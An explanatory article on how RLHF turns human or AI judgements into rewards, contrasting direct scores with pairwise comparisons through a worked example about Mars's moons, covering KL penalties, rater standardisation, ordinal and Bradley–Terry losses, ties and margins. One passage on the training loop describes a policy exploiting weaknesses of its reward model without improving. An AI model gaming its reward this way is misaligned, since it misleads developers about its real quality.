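# Learning a reward from direct scores or from pairwise comparisons

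## What an overseer can be asked, and how the answer becomes a reward

Reward learning trains an AI system on judgements of its work. A judge answers questions about the system's outputs, and a program turns many such answers into a function that gives any output a number. Further training then makes outputs with high numbers more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes as the predominant method for aligning large language models, or getting them to behave as people want. The judge might score each output, rate its separate qualities, or say which of two outputs is better, and these answers carry different information about what the judge wants.

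Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a large body of writing, until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. Plausible continuations include rude, false and useless ones, and fine-tuning is further training that narrows this range. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given prompt, such as a user's request. A reward is a number that measures how good an output is. During training, the policy produces outputs, and the training algorithm makes those with higher rewards more likely.

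In a video game, the reward can be the points on the screen. A good summary or a kind reply has no such score, so the signal has to come from the judgements of an overseer, which can be a person, a group or an AI judge. We can imagine a true reward behind these judgements, a function that measures how good every output is by the overseer's standards. Researchers know the true reward only in simulations, where they wrote it themselves. Elsewhere it is a working assumption, and Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, caution that it might not exist where judgements are subjective and possibly inconsistent, as with matters of taste.

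### Four answers to one prompt

Suppose the prompt is "How many moons does Mars have?" and the policy can give four answers. Answer A is "Two, Phobos and Deimos." Answer B is a long paragraph about the history of astronomy that ends with the right number. Answer C is "One." Answer D is a long paragraph that ends with the wrong number.

The four answers differ in two features: whether they are correct and whether they are concise. A feature is any property of an output that one can describe. This overseer values correctness at 3 and concision at 1 and adds the two, so the true rewards are 4 for A, 3 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D. A reward that sums a separate amount for each feature is called an additive reward. A real overseer's rewards may not be additive, but in this example anyone can compare the rewards a method recovers with the true ones.

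### The training loop

In principle, the overseer could supply every reward personally. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, judged this "prohibitively expensive" for simulated robots and Atari games, because their kind of system needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They instead fitted a reward model, a second network that learns to predict the overseer's judgements and supplies the rewards during training. People then had to judge less than 1 percent of what the system did. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, also needed few judgements relative to the amount of training. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a chosen style. They collected 5,000 human judgements and ran 2 million training episodes, each consisting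 of one output and its reward, which is 400 episodes per judgement.

For text, the reward model is usually a language model too. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes the standard method, in which developers add a small final layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and an output together. The network already represents a good deal about language before it is trained on any judgements, so the judgements only have to teach it what the overseer likes.

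The whole procedure runs as a loop.

1. The policy produces several outputs for each of many prompts. Ziegler and colleagues drew four per prompt. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, drew between four and nine.
2. The overseer answers a question about these outputs, and the developers store the answer. For InstructGPT the overseer was a team of about 40 contractors.
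3. The developers adjust the reward model until its numbers predict the stored answers as well as possible. If the answers are scores, its number for an output should land near the score that the overseer gave. If they are comparisons, the preferred output should get the larger number.
4. The policy trains against the reward model. It produces fresh outputs, the reward model gives each one a number, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of the outputs with higher numbers. The overseer takes no part in this step.
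5. The overseer judges outputs from the improved policy, the developers refit the reward model, and training continues.

The fourth step is where things can go wrong. A reward model learns from judgements of one range of outputs, and its predictions become unreliable outside that range. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, a policy that drifts too far from its starting point may exploit weaknesses of the reward model without getting any better. The usual guard is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Ziegler and colleagues train the policy on this modified reward:

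R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the output and r is the reward model's score. The output has probability π(y|x) under the policy being trained and ρ(y|x) under the model that training started from. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training has made an output ten times as likely, the logarithm of the ratio is about 2.3, and the penalty subtracts 2.3β from the output's reward. The penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is reliable and preserves some variety in the outputs. In the style experiments, the human judges were asked only about style, so the penalty also served to keep the text coherent and on topic.

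In the Mars example, suppose the starting model gives each of the four answers a probability of one quarter and the reward model is perfect. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives answer A. With the penalty, the best policy multiplies each starting probability by the exponential of r/β and rescales the results to sum to one. At β = 1, it gives A 70 percent of the time, B 26, C 3 and D 1. At β = 4, the stronger penalty keeps the probabilities closer to one quarter, at 38, 30, 18 and 14 percent. So with the penalty, the best policy depends on how far apart the rewards are as well as on which is highest.

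The fifth step matters more for some tasks than for others. Ziegler and colleagues trained two versions of a model to summarise Reddit posts, one with judgements collected throughout training and one with only judgements of the original model's outputs. People preferred the first version 71 percent of the time. On the style tasks, they preferred the two versions about equally. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, and some from later policies.

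Before the loop, they also trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts. Imitation needs people who can produce a good output, but the loop only needs people who can recognise one. Christiano and colleagues used that difference to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, with about an hour of feedback from people who could hardly have demonstrated the movement by controlling the robot's joints. The difference is smaller in language, but Liu and colleagues note that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one.

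### Three questions about the same outputs

Developers can choose what the overseer judges in the second step of the loop. They can ask for a score, which is a number for one output on its own, such as 4 out of 5. They can ask about features, such as whether an answer is correct or concise. They can also ask for a comparison, which is a judgement of which of two outputs is better. Metz and colleagues catalogue many other channels, including demonstrations, corrections and free-form comments, but these three cover most of what developers collect when they want a number for each output.

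The InstructGPT contractors answered all three. They first rated each output's overall quality from 1 to 7. They then answered yes or no to a list of questions about it, including whether it failed to follow the instruction, made up facts, gave harmful advice or contained violent content. Finally, they ranked all the outputs for the prompt from best to worst. Ranking produces many comparisons at once, since four ranked outputs contain six pairs and nine contain thirty-six. The reward model was trained only on the rankings, while the ratings and yes-or-no labels were used to evaluate the finished models.

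An overseer who makes no mistakes would leave these records of the Mars answers:

| Answer | True reward | Score from 1 to 5 | Correct? | Concise? | Preferred over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | yes | yes | B, C, D |
| B | 3 | 4 | yes | no | C, D |
| C | 1 | 2 | no | yes | D |
| D | 0 | 1 | no | no | none |

The scores here are the true rewards plus one. This shift is harmless because adding the same amount to every output's reward doesn't change which output the policy prefers. The feature columns describe the answers fully but contain no rewards. Someone still has to supply the values 3 and 1, and a person who swapped them by mistake would rank the short wrong answer above the long right one. The comparisons put the four answers in the correct order, but an overseer who valued correctness at 30 instead of 3 would have made the same six choices.

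A developer can also ask for less than a full set of comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues had people pick only the best of four outputs. For the Mars prompt, that would show that A beats the other three, but not how B, C and D rank.

### Cardinal and ordinal data

Data are cardinal when the distances between values carry information, and ordinal when only the order does. For example, the finishing times of a race are cardinal because they show how far apart the runners finished, while the finishing places are ordinal. Preference strength is how much better one output is than another, and only cardinal data record it directly.

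Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, define the cardinal reading strictly. An improvement of 5 units of reward must be worth exactly as much as five separate improvements of 1 unit each. They argue that an ordinary rating scale does not meet this standard, because an output rated 5 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times as good as one rated 1 out of 5.

Scores are often cardinal and comparisons ordinal, but the form of the question doesn't guarantee this. The scores in the table, 5, 4, 2 and 1, are cardinal because this overseer spaced them to match the true rewards. A colleague with the same values might feel that a short wrong answer deserves a middling mark and give 5, 4, 3 and 1. The order is the same, but the gap between B and C has shrunk from 2 to 1 and the gap between C and D has grown from 1 to 2, so anyone who treats these gaps as differences in true reward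 will be misled.

Some developers therefore use only the order of the scores. *WildReward* (2026) sorts the reactions of chatbot users into four grades, numbered 1 to 4, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. It then fits the reward model by ordinal regression, a statistical method that uses the order of the grades without assuming equal steps between them. Questions about pairs can also yield cardinal data, which measure how much better one output is than the other. Whitfill and Slocum showed people two outputs and asked how much they would pay to move from the worse to the better.

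The spacing between rewards affects the trained policy, even when their order is correct. Suppose a reward model ranks the Mars answers correctly but spaces them evenly, at 3, 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1, the best policy under this reward gives a wrong answer 12 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent under the true reward. This error can't be detected from the order of the four answers alone.

### Current practice

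RLHF researchers settled on comparisons early. Christiano and colleagues asked people to choose the better of two short video clips rather than give an absolute score, mainly because people found this easier in some tasks. The two OpenAI projects on language models later used comparisons too. Metz and colleagues note that pairwise preferences have become so common that many readers take RLHF to mean reinforcement learning from human *preferences*.

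Scores and feature ratings remain in use, however, and an AI judge now often supplies them using a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), a language model checks each criterion separately, for example whether the answer cites the correct theorem, and records 1 or 0. The weights are then used to combine these verdicts into one score. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, describe adding up the points for the criteria an answer satisfies as a common approach. This is the same kind of additive reward as in the Mars example. The verdicts can also be finer than yes or no. In *ActReview* (2026), a project that trains models to write peer reviews, the judge rates each requirement with a whole number from 1 to 5, and the program rescales these ratings to between 0 and 1 before weighting them.

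An AI judge can assess every output during training, so developers can use its verdicts directly as rewards, without a separate reward model. Scores are more convenient for this than comparisons. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) points out that judges who compare pairs give relative preferences and no independent score for each output, which complicates this direct use. AI judging still costs money, and Yazdani and colleagues note that a longer rubric requires more requests to the judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small language model on medical and scientific rubrics with five different AI judges, and found that changing only the judge produced a substantial spread in the resulting models' scores.

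## Learning a reward from direct scores

A score is already a number, so it needs less work than other judgements to become a reward. The reward model only has to predict scores for outputs nobody has scored. But a 4 from one person may mean the same as a 3 from another, or as a 5 from the same person a month later.

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to a German-to-English translation system that they wanted to adapt to TED talks. They asked 16 university students to score 800 translations and turned the scores into rewards in four steps.

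1. Show the rater one output and a scale. The students saw a German sentence, its translation and five options from "very bad" to "very good". The scale can be coarser or finer. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-Blender*, built an interface with a slider that experimenters can set to two positions or to many.
2. Standardise each rater's scores. Subtract the rater's own average from every score, then divide by the rater's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. A result of 1 means one standard deviation above that rater's average.
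3. Average the standardised scores that different raters gave to the same output, and rescale the averages to run from 0 to 1.
4. Fit a reward model to the results.

For a single output, the fitting step uses this loss, a number that training tries to make small:

loss = (s − r(x, y))²

Here s is the processed score and r(x, y) is the reward model's prediction. The average of this loss over all scored outputs is the mean squared error. If three people score the same output 5, 5 and 2, the prediction with the smallest error is their mean, 4, which doesn't show that they disagreed. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used the same loss to train a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to predict helpfulness scores from 0 to 4.

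Because 800 translations are very few for training a network, Kreutzer and colleagues drew about 80 percent of the training batches from 90,000 other translations, which a program had scored by their overlap with reference translations. Training the translation system directly on the students' scores raised its result on BLEU, a standard overlap measure, from 27.0 to 27.5. Training it on the reward model's predictions instead raised the result to 28.1.

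A robot's movement has many steps, and an overseer usually scores a stretch of them at once. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, give the loss for this case, in which the rewards for the steps have to add up to the score:

loss = (s − [r(z₁, a₁) + r(z₂, a₂) + … + r(zₖ, aₖ)])²

Each z is the situation at one step and each a is the action taken there. If a three-step segment scores 6, the loss is zero whether the step rewards are 2, 2 and 2 or 6, 0 and 0. The model can learn how to divide the score among the steps only from other segments with similar steps. To save human effort, Muslimani and Taylor collect 50,000 steps from a random policy, label every step with the lowest possible reward, and fit the model to those labels before anyone scores anything. Some of the labels are wrong, but not by much, because a random policy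 rarely does anything useful.

### A harsh rater and a lenient one

Suppose two people score the Mars answers from 1 to 10. They agree about everything except how generous to be.

| Answer | True reward | Harsh rater | Lenient rater | Average of the two | Standardised score, either rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short, right) | 4 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 1.26 |
| B (long, right) | 3 | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | 0.63 |
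| C (short, wrong) | 1 | 2 | 7 | 4.5 | −0.63 |
| D (long, wrong) | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | −1.26 |

When both people score all four answers, the raw averages are already correct, since each is the true reward plus 3.5. Standardising makes the two raters agree exactly, but it also changes the units. The gap between A and D shrinks from 4 to about 2.5, so to keep the same policy, a developer has to lower β in the KL penalty from 1 to 0.63.

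Standardising helps when the raters divide the work. Suppose the harsh rater scores only A and D, and the lenient rater only B and C. The raw scores are then 5 for A, 9 for B, 7 for C and 1 for D, and a model fitted to them ranks the short wrong answer above the short right one. After standardising, A and B both get 1, while C and D both get −1. The right answers again rank above the wrong ones, but A now ties with B. Dividing by the standard deviation causes the tie, because it stretches the lenient rater's two-point gap to match the harsh rater's four-point gap. Subtracting only each rater's average gives 2, 1, −1 and −2, which gets all the gaps right.

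That worked because the two pairs of answers were equally good on average. If the harsh rater instead scores A and B, and the lenient rater scores C and D, standardising gives A and C a score of 1, and B and D a score of −1. A policy that starts with equal probabilities and trains on these rewards will give a wrong answer half the time, whatever the value of β. Subtracting averages alone also fails, because both corrections assume that a low average means a strict rater, when it may mean that the rater saw poor outputs. If these two raters had been equally strict, the raw scores would have been right and standardising would have distorted them.

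Developers can deal with this in two ways. They can assign outputs to raters at random, so that each rater's outputs have a similar average quality if each person scores enough of them. They can also have raters score some of the same outputs. If the harsh rater gives B a 4 and the lenient rater gives it a 9, they differ by 5. Subtracting 5 from the lenient rater's other scores gives the correct scores, 2 for C and 1 for D. This correction only works if the raters differ by a constant amount.

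Standardising the scores of real raters improved their agreement modestly. Kreutzer and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Standardising raised it from 0.23 to 0.28. The student raters used the scale differently from one another, but most of their disagreement had other causes.

### Scores as ordered classes

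Fitting by squared error assumes that the step from "bad" to "neutral" is as large as the step from "neutral" to "good". White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, drop this assumption and treat the marks as ordered classes. In their experiments, people watched one- or two-second clips of a simulated robot and assigned each to a class.

The reward model predicts a reward for every step of a clip and adds them up. The program rescales these totals so that the lowest in the data is 0 and the highest is 1. It then places boundaries between the classes so that each class contains as many clips as the rater put there. A harsh rater who called few clips good therefore gets a high boundary for "good". If R is a clip's rescaled total and class i lies between boundaries Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁, the predicted probability that the rater chose class i is:

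Q(i) = exp[−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)] / Σⱼ exp[−k(R − Bⱼ)(R − Bⱼ₊₁)]

The exponent is positive when R lies between the class's boundaries and negative outside them. The constant k reflects how noisy the ratings are. The loss is −log Q for the class the rater chose.

*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) argues that this kind of loss treats the classes independently and ignores their order, and adds a regression model to compensate. This is true of many classifiers but seems too strong here, because the boundaries put the classes in order, so the loss is larger when the model's placement is further from the rater's class. With five equal classes, k = 30 and a clip the rater put in the lowest class, the loss is about 1.7 if the model places the clip in the middle of the second-lowest class and about 19.5 if it places it in the middle of the top class.

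Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, found a more serious problem, which is that the loss pulls the predicted rewards of clips in a class towards the middle of that class's range. Suppose a rater calls A good, B and C neutral, and D bad. On the rescaled range, the true rewards of B and C are 0.75 and 0.25, but the loss is lower if both are predicted to be 0.5. So the true reward may not be the best fit, even when the ratings contain no mistakes.

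Their alternative, R4, uses only the order of the classes. At each training step, it takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted reward, and computes the mean squared difference between rank and class. For three clips from classes 1, 2 and 0 with predicted ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so training uses a smoothed version that changes gradually. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, with error-free ratings and a model able to represent the true reward, the best-fitting rewards are exactly those that place every clip above all clips from lower classes. In the example, B and C can take any values between those of D and A. Unlike the older loss, R4 doesn't push B and C toward the same value, though it still doesn't determine which is better. In a study with eight human raters and two robot tasks, policies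 trained with R4 learned faster and performed better than those trained with the older loss.

### Good and bad labels

The coarsest scale has two classes. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from answers labeled correct or incorrect. The model predicts a probability p that an answer is correct, and the loss is −log p for a correct answer and −log(1 − p) for an incorrect one. For the Mars prompt, such a model would learn to score A and B above C and D, but would learn nothing about length.

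Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, do without a separate reward model and train the policy on good and bad labels directly. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. KTO starts from the same ratio as the KL penalty:

u = log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

loss for a good output = λ_good · [1 − σ(β(u − z))]

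loss for a bad output = λ_bad · [1 − σ(β(z − u))]

A positive u means training has made the output more likely. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The reference point z is the policy's overall divergence from the starting model. Training lowers the loss by pushing u above z for good outputs and below it for bad ones. If the policy raises a good output's probability through a crude change that also moves it far from the starting model, z rises too and cancels the gain.

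The weights λ_good and λ_bad correct for unequal numbers of labels. When there is one good example for every ten bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting the good examples 10 to 15 times as heavily as the bad ones. Because σ flattens out at both ends, examples to which the policy already assigns very high or very low probability have little effect. This protects against mislabelled outputs, but the policy may fail to learn from correct labels that are hard to fit. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that, for a simple two-class predictor, KTO reduces to a variant of logistic regression, the usual statistical method for yes-or-no data. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies KTO to models that generate text by gradually refining it.

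A developer can turn scores into labels by choosing a threshold, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving extreme scores more weight. But a threshold does not remove differences between raters, so the developer has to make the scores comparable first. For example, if every score above 5 counts as good, the lenient rater's four Mars answers are all labeled good and the harsh rater's are all labeled bad.

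### Approval in real time

Earlier work used human scores as immediate feedback. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which a person watches a program play a game and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. After each key press, the program compares the signal with the approval it predicted and updates its model to reduce the error. It then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, TAMER does not add up future rewards, because a trainer who understands the game already considers a move's consequences when judging it. TAMER also ignores moments without a key press, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

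In Tetris, a person has time to judge each move. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car rocks back and forth to climb a hill, the program acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to respond to a single action. Knox and Stone therefore spread each signal over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. Nine people used TAMER to train Tetris players, which cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. Programs that learned without a trainer took longer but eventually did far better, with the best clearing more than 500,000 lines after 3,000 games.

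### Where scales fail

More scores do not necessarily make up for unreliable ones. Kreutzer and colleagues describe an earlier, failed attempt to improve an online shop's translations using 148,000 user ratings on a five-star scale. They blame the unreliability of the users' ratings, because related methods had worked with simulated ratings in the same domain.

One cause of unreliable scores is drift in a rater's standards. Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the program improved, although they did not test this. An overseer who sees mostly wrong answers in the first week might give C a 4, then give B a 4 a month later, when most answers are right. The reward model would learn that B and C are equally good. Standardising each week's scores separately would not help, because it would erase the real improvement in the later outputs. Mixing a few old outputs into each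 new session would measure the shift, just as shared outputs measure the difference between two raters. Kharyal and colleagues change the rating classes during training. They start with fine divisions of poor behaviour, then merge those classes into one and add new ones for better behaviour. They tested this with simulated raters, whose standards don't drift as a person's might. White and colleagues also name fatigue and lapses of attention as causes of inconsistency, and leave the remedy to future work.

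A wide range of rewards causes problems even when every score is accurate. Suppose the training data include a task whose best output has a score of 1,000. A prediction that is 10 percent too low there adds 10,000 to the squared error, while swapping the predictions for A and D on the Mars prompt adds only 32. Training will therefore mostly reduce the errors on large values. Christiano and colleagues found that predicting scores worked much worse than predicting comparisons in their simulated robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In Atari games, they clipped the rewards, so the model in effect predicted only whether a reward was positive or negative. Clipping removes the large values but also the distinctions among them. If every reward above 1 became 1, A, B and C would all have the same reward.

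A five-point scale avoids large values from the start, but once a policy is good enough that most outputs earn a 5, the scores no longer show which are best. Standardising can make this worse. If a rater gives nine 5s and one 4, the standard deviation is 0.3, so the 4 becomes −3, much further below average than the long wrong answer in the table. Adding new classes at the top makes it possible to distinguish some of the best outputs again. R4 also counts rare classes as heavily as crowded ones, since it draws one clip from each, but it cannot separate outputs within the top class.

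A coarse scale can hide differences between answers at any score. Wang and colleagues had annotators score two answers from 0 to 4 and then say which was better. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, the annotators still consistently preferred one answer 45.5 percent of the time. Some of this agreement must be chance, because the annotators could not declare a tie, and three people choosing at random would all pick the same answer a quarter of the time. When there were four or five annotators, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements, which makes chance agreement even more likely. Even so, the finding suggests that a five-point scale misses some differences that people can see.

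A finer scale helps up to a point. When a researcher in White's group rated clips of a running robot, three to seven classes worked better than two or eight, though the group ran only three trials for each number of classes. Averaging several raters' scores also produces values between the marks, so scores of 4, 4 and 5 become 4.33. To capture differences too small for any practical scale, White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings to get a rough picture of the reward, then asking people to compare pairs of similar outputs.

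## Learning a reward from pairwise comparisons

A comparison shows which answer a person prefers, but not by how much. A reward model infers how far apart two answers are in reward from how often people disagree about them. People nearly always agree when they compare a good answer with a terrible one, but they often split when the two answers are similar. The closer the split is to even, the closer the two answers are in reward.

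### From noisy judgements to probabilities

Suppose a person who compares two answers perceives each one's true reward plus a random error, then picks the answer with the higher total. With errors e_A and e_B, the person picks A over B when:

r(A) + e_A > r(B) + e_B

This is the same as e_B − e_A < r(A) − r(B), so the chance of picking A is the chance that the difference in errors is smaller than the gap in reward. Calculating that chance requires an assumption about the errors. The usual one is that each error comes independently from the same Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution, which gives:

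P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(r(A) − r(B))])

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Assuming normally distributed errors instead gives Thurstone's 1927 model, which has a similar S-shaped curve.

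Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the model assumes that every answer has one fixed true reward, that each annotator judges it with some personal bias, and that the differences between biases follow the same logistic curve for every pair. The last assumption is strong because it means that two long technical answers are no harder to compare than two short ones with the same gap in reward.

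For the Mars answers, whose true rewards are 4, 3, 1 and 0, the model predicts these choices:

| Pair | Gap in true reward | Chance of choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 73% |
| C and D | 1 | 73% |
| B and C | 2 | 88% |
| A and C | 3 | 95% |
| B and D | 3 | 95% |
| A and D | 4 | 98% |

A developer can reverse the calculation to get the gap in reward from people's choices. If a share p of people choose the better answer, the gap is log[p/(1 − p)]. When 73 of 100 people choose A over B, the gap is log(73/27), or 1.0. When 88 choose B over C, it is 2.0. Adding these gives a gap of 3 between A and C, even if nobody has compared them. The calculation recovers only the gaps, so rewards of 104, 103, 101 and 100 would fit the choices equally well.

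Noisy choices also show how much correctness is worth to the overseer, which error-free choices do not. The overseer prefers the short wrong answer C to the long right answer B 12 percent of the time if correctness is worth 3, and almost never if it is worth 30.

Wide gaps in reward are harder to measure than narrow ones. If 97 people instead of 95 choose A over C, the estimated gap rises from 2.9 to 3.5. The same change between A and B, from 73 people to 75, moves the estimate only from 1.0 to 1.1. Sun and colleagues therefore conclude that the two items in a pair should be fairly close in reward.

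### What one label does

To fit the reward model, developers choose the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. For one comparison, in which the person preferred y₊ to y₋, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

This is the cross-entropy loss. Let p be the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the person made. The gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each reward, is then:

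∂loss/∂r(x, y₊) = −(1 − p)

∂loss/∂r(x, y₋) = +(1 − p)

Training moves each reward in the direction that lowers the loss. One label therefore raises the preferred answer's reward and lowers the other's by the same amount, and the change is larger when the model gave that choice a lower probability. Suppose both rewards start at 0, so p is 0.5. With a step size of 1, the label moves them to 0.5 and −0.5. The model now gives that choice a probability of 0.73, so a second identical label moves each reward by only 0.27. If the other answer's reward had instead started 3 higher than the preferred answer's, one label would have moved each reward by 0.95.

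Labels that disagree keep the reward gap from growing forever. Suppose 73 people choose A and 27 choose B. When the gap reaches 1, each vote for A pushes it up with a strength of 0.27, and each vote for B pushes it down with a strength of 0.73. The totals, 73 × 0.27 and 27 × 0.73, are equal, so the gap stays at 1.

In a real reward model, one network produces all the rewards, so a label on the Mars prompt also shifts the rewards of similar answers to other prompts. Liu, Shi and Sun describe the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features and fitting it amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Answers A and B differ only in concision, so comparing them changes only the weight on concision.

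### Ties and careless answers

People sometimes see no difference between two clips. Christiano and colleagues let them declare a tie or say they could not compare the pair. The researchers dropped the incomparable pairs and counted each tie as half a vote for each clip. If d is the difference in predicted reward between the two clips, the loss for a tie is −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d), which is smallest when d is zero.

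The Rao–Kupper model treats a tie as a third possible outcome:

P(A beats B) = exp[r(A)] / (exp[r(A)] + λ · exp[r(B)])

The constant λ is at least 1 and sets how often people declare ties. If λ is 2 and the two answers have equal rewards, each wins a third of the comparisons and the rest are ties. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, consider modeling ties unnecessary for training a policy, which requires rewards but not predictions of ties.

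People also press the wrong button. In the Bradley–Terry model, errors become vanishingly rare as the gap grows, but a slip can happen on any pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random:

P(A over B) = 0.9 · σ(r(A) − r(B)) + 0.05

This change reduces the loss from a slip on a pair with a gap of 10 from 10 to about 3, and the slip barely moves the rewards instead of pushing them together with almost full force. But the assumed rate of random answers has to be roughly right. If people never answer at random but the formula assumes they sometimes do, the 88 percent who prefer B to C imply a gap of 2.5 instead of 2. No finite gap fits the 95 percent who prefer A to C, because the formula never quite reaches 95 percent.

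### Graded answers

Annotators can also say how much better one output is than the other. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes over a million comparisons with four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Wang and colleagues used three grades in each direction, "slightly better", "better" and "much better", and allowed no ties, to make annotators look closely for differences.

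Llama 2's developers put the grade inside the logistic function, as a margin m that is larger for stronger preferences. Wang and colleagues also tried it outside, as a weight:

margin loss = −log σ(d − m)

scaled loss = −m · log σ(d)

Here d is the preferred output's predicted reward minus the other's. Wang and colleagues set m to 1, 2 or 3. For a label of "much better", the push on each reward depends on the gap so far:

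| Gap so far | Loss without grades | Margin loss, m = 3 | Scaled loss, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

The margin loss has a large gradient until the gap exceeds 3, so the grade acts as a distance in units of reward. The scaled loss has the same effect as entering the label three times, so the model learns more from strong preferences, but the loss doesn't specify how large any gap should be.

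Both losses change the fitted gaps. If 73 people call A slightly better than B and 27 call B slightly better than A, a margin of 1 on every label widens the fitted gap from 1 to about 1.6. The scaled loss leaves it at 1, because every label has the same weight. But if 60 people call A much better and 40 call B slightly better, the scaled loss counts each "much better" label three times, for 180 votes against 40, and the gap grows from 0.4 to 1.5. This is reasonable if "much better" means three times as much as "slightly better", but the labels don't show whether it does.

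Margins can also come from scores. *UltraFeedback* (2023) describes a reward model whose margin is the difference between the two outputs' scores. Because the model's training datasets used different scales, the developers rescaled the margins to between 0 and 1 to keep training stable. This makes the margins similar in size, but a difference that counts as large in one dataset may still count as small in another.

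Reports on the benefit of margins are mixed. The Llama 2 developers found that a margin improved their helpfulness model, especially on pairs that were easy to tell apart. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports a gain from adding margins to all the data, but only a minor one from using margins alone on strong preferences, where the rewards were already far apart. Meta later dropped the margin, citing "diminishing improvements after data scaling" in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

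### Grades as shares of people

Liu, Pan and colleagues interpret a grade as a probability. They propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75 percent of people would prefer this output. The label z is then 0.75, and the loss is:

loss = −z · log σ(d) − (1 − z) · log σ(−d)

An ordinary choice has a z of 1 or 0, and a tie has a z of 0.5. When z is 0.75, the best gap is log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. The definition of the grade fixes the size of the gap, so no one has to choose a margin or a weight.

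The method assumes that the labels are right on average. If 80 percent of people prefer an output, annotators with three options might call it better 60 percent of the time and equal 40 percent, which averages to 0.8 when "better" counts as 1 and "equal" as 0.5. When this assumption holds, coarse and fine labels lead to the same reward given unlimited data. With limited data, Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that finer labels give a tighter bound on the reward model's error, because each label contains less random variation.

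They tested this by training two small language models as reward models on labels from a much larger reward model. On a benchmark unlike the training data, the accuracy of the model based on Llama rose from 76.7 percent with two-way choices to 80.2 percent with three levels, 81.0 percent with five, and 81.9 percent with exact probabilities. On data like the training set, accuracy rose only from 93.3 to 93.8 percent. Because a program generated the labels to be right on average, the gains show what finer grades could add if people used them as instructed, but people may be poor at guessing what 75 percent of others would choose.

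### Perfect agreement and single labels

If everyone prefers A to B, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. For the six error-free choices among the Mars answers, the total loss is 0.87 under the true rewards and about 0.0001 when every reward is multiplied by 10. The inflated rewards still rank the answers correctly, but they make the KL penalty weaker relative to the rewards. At β = 1, the best policy gives answer A practically every time, compared with 70 percent of the time under the true rewards.

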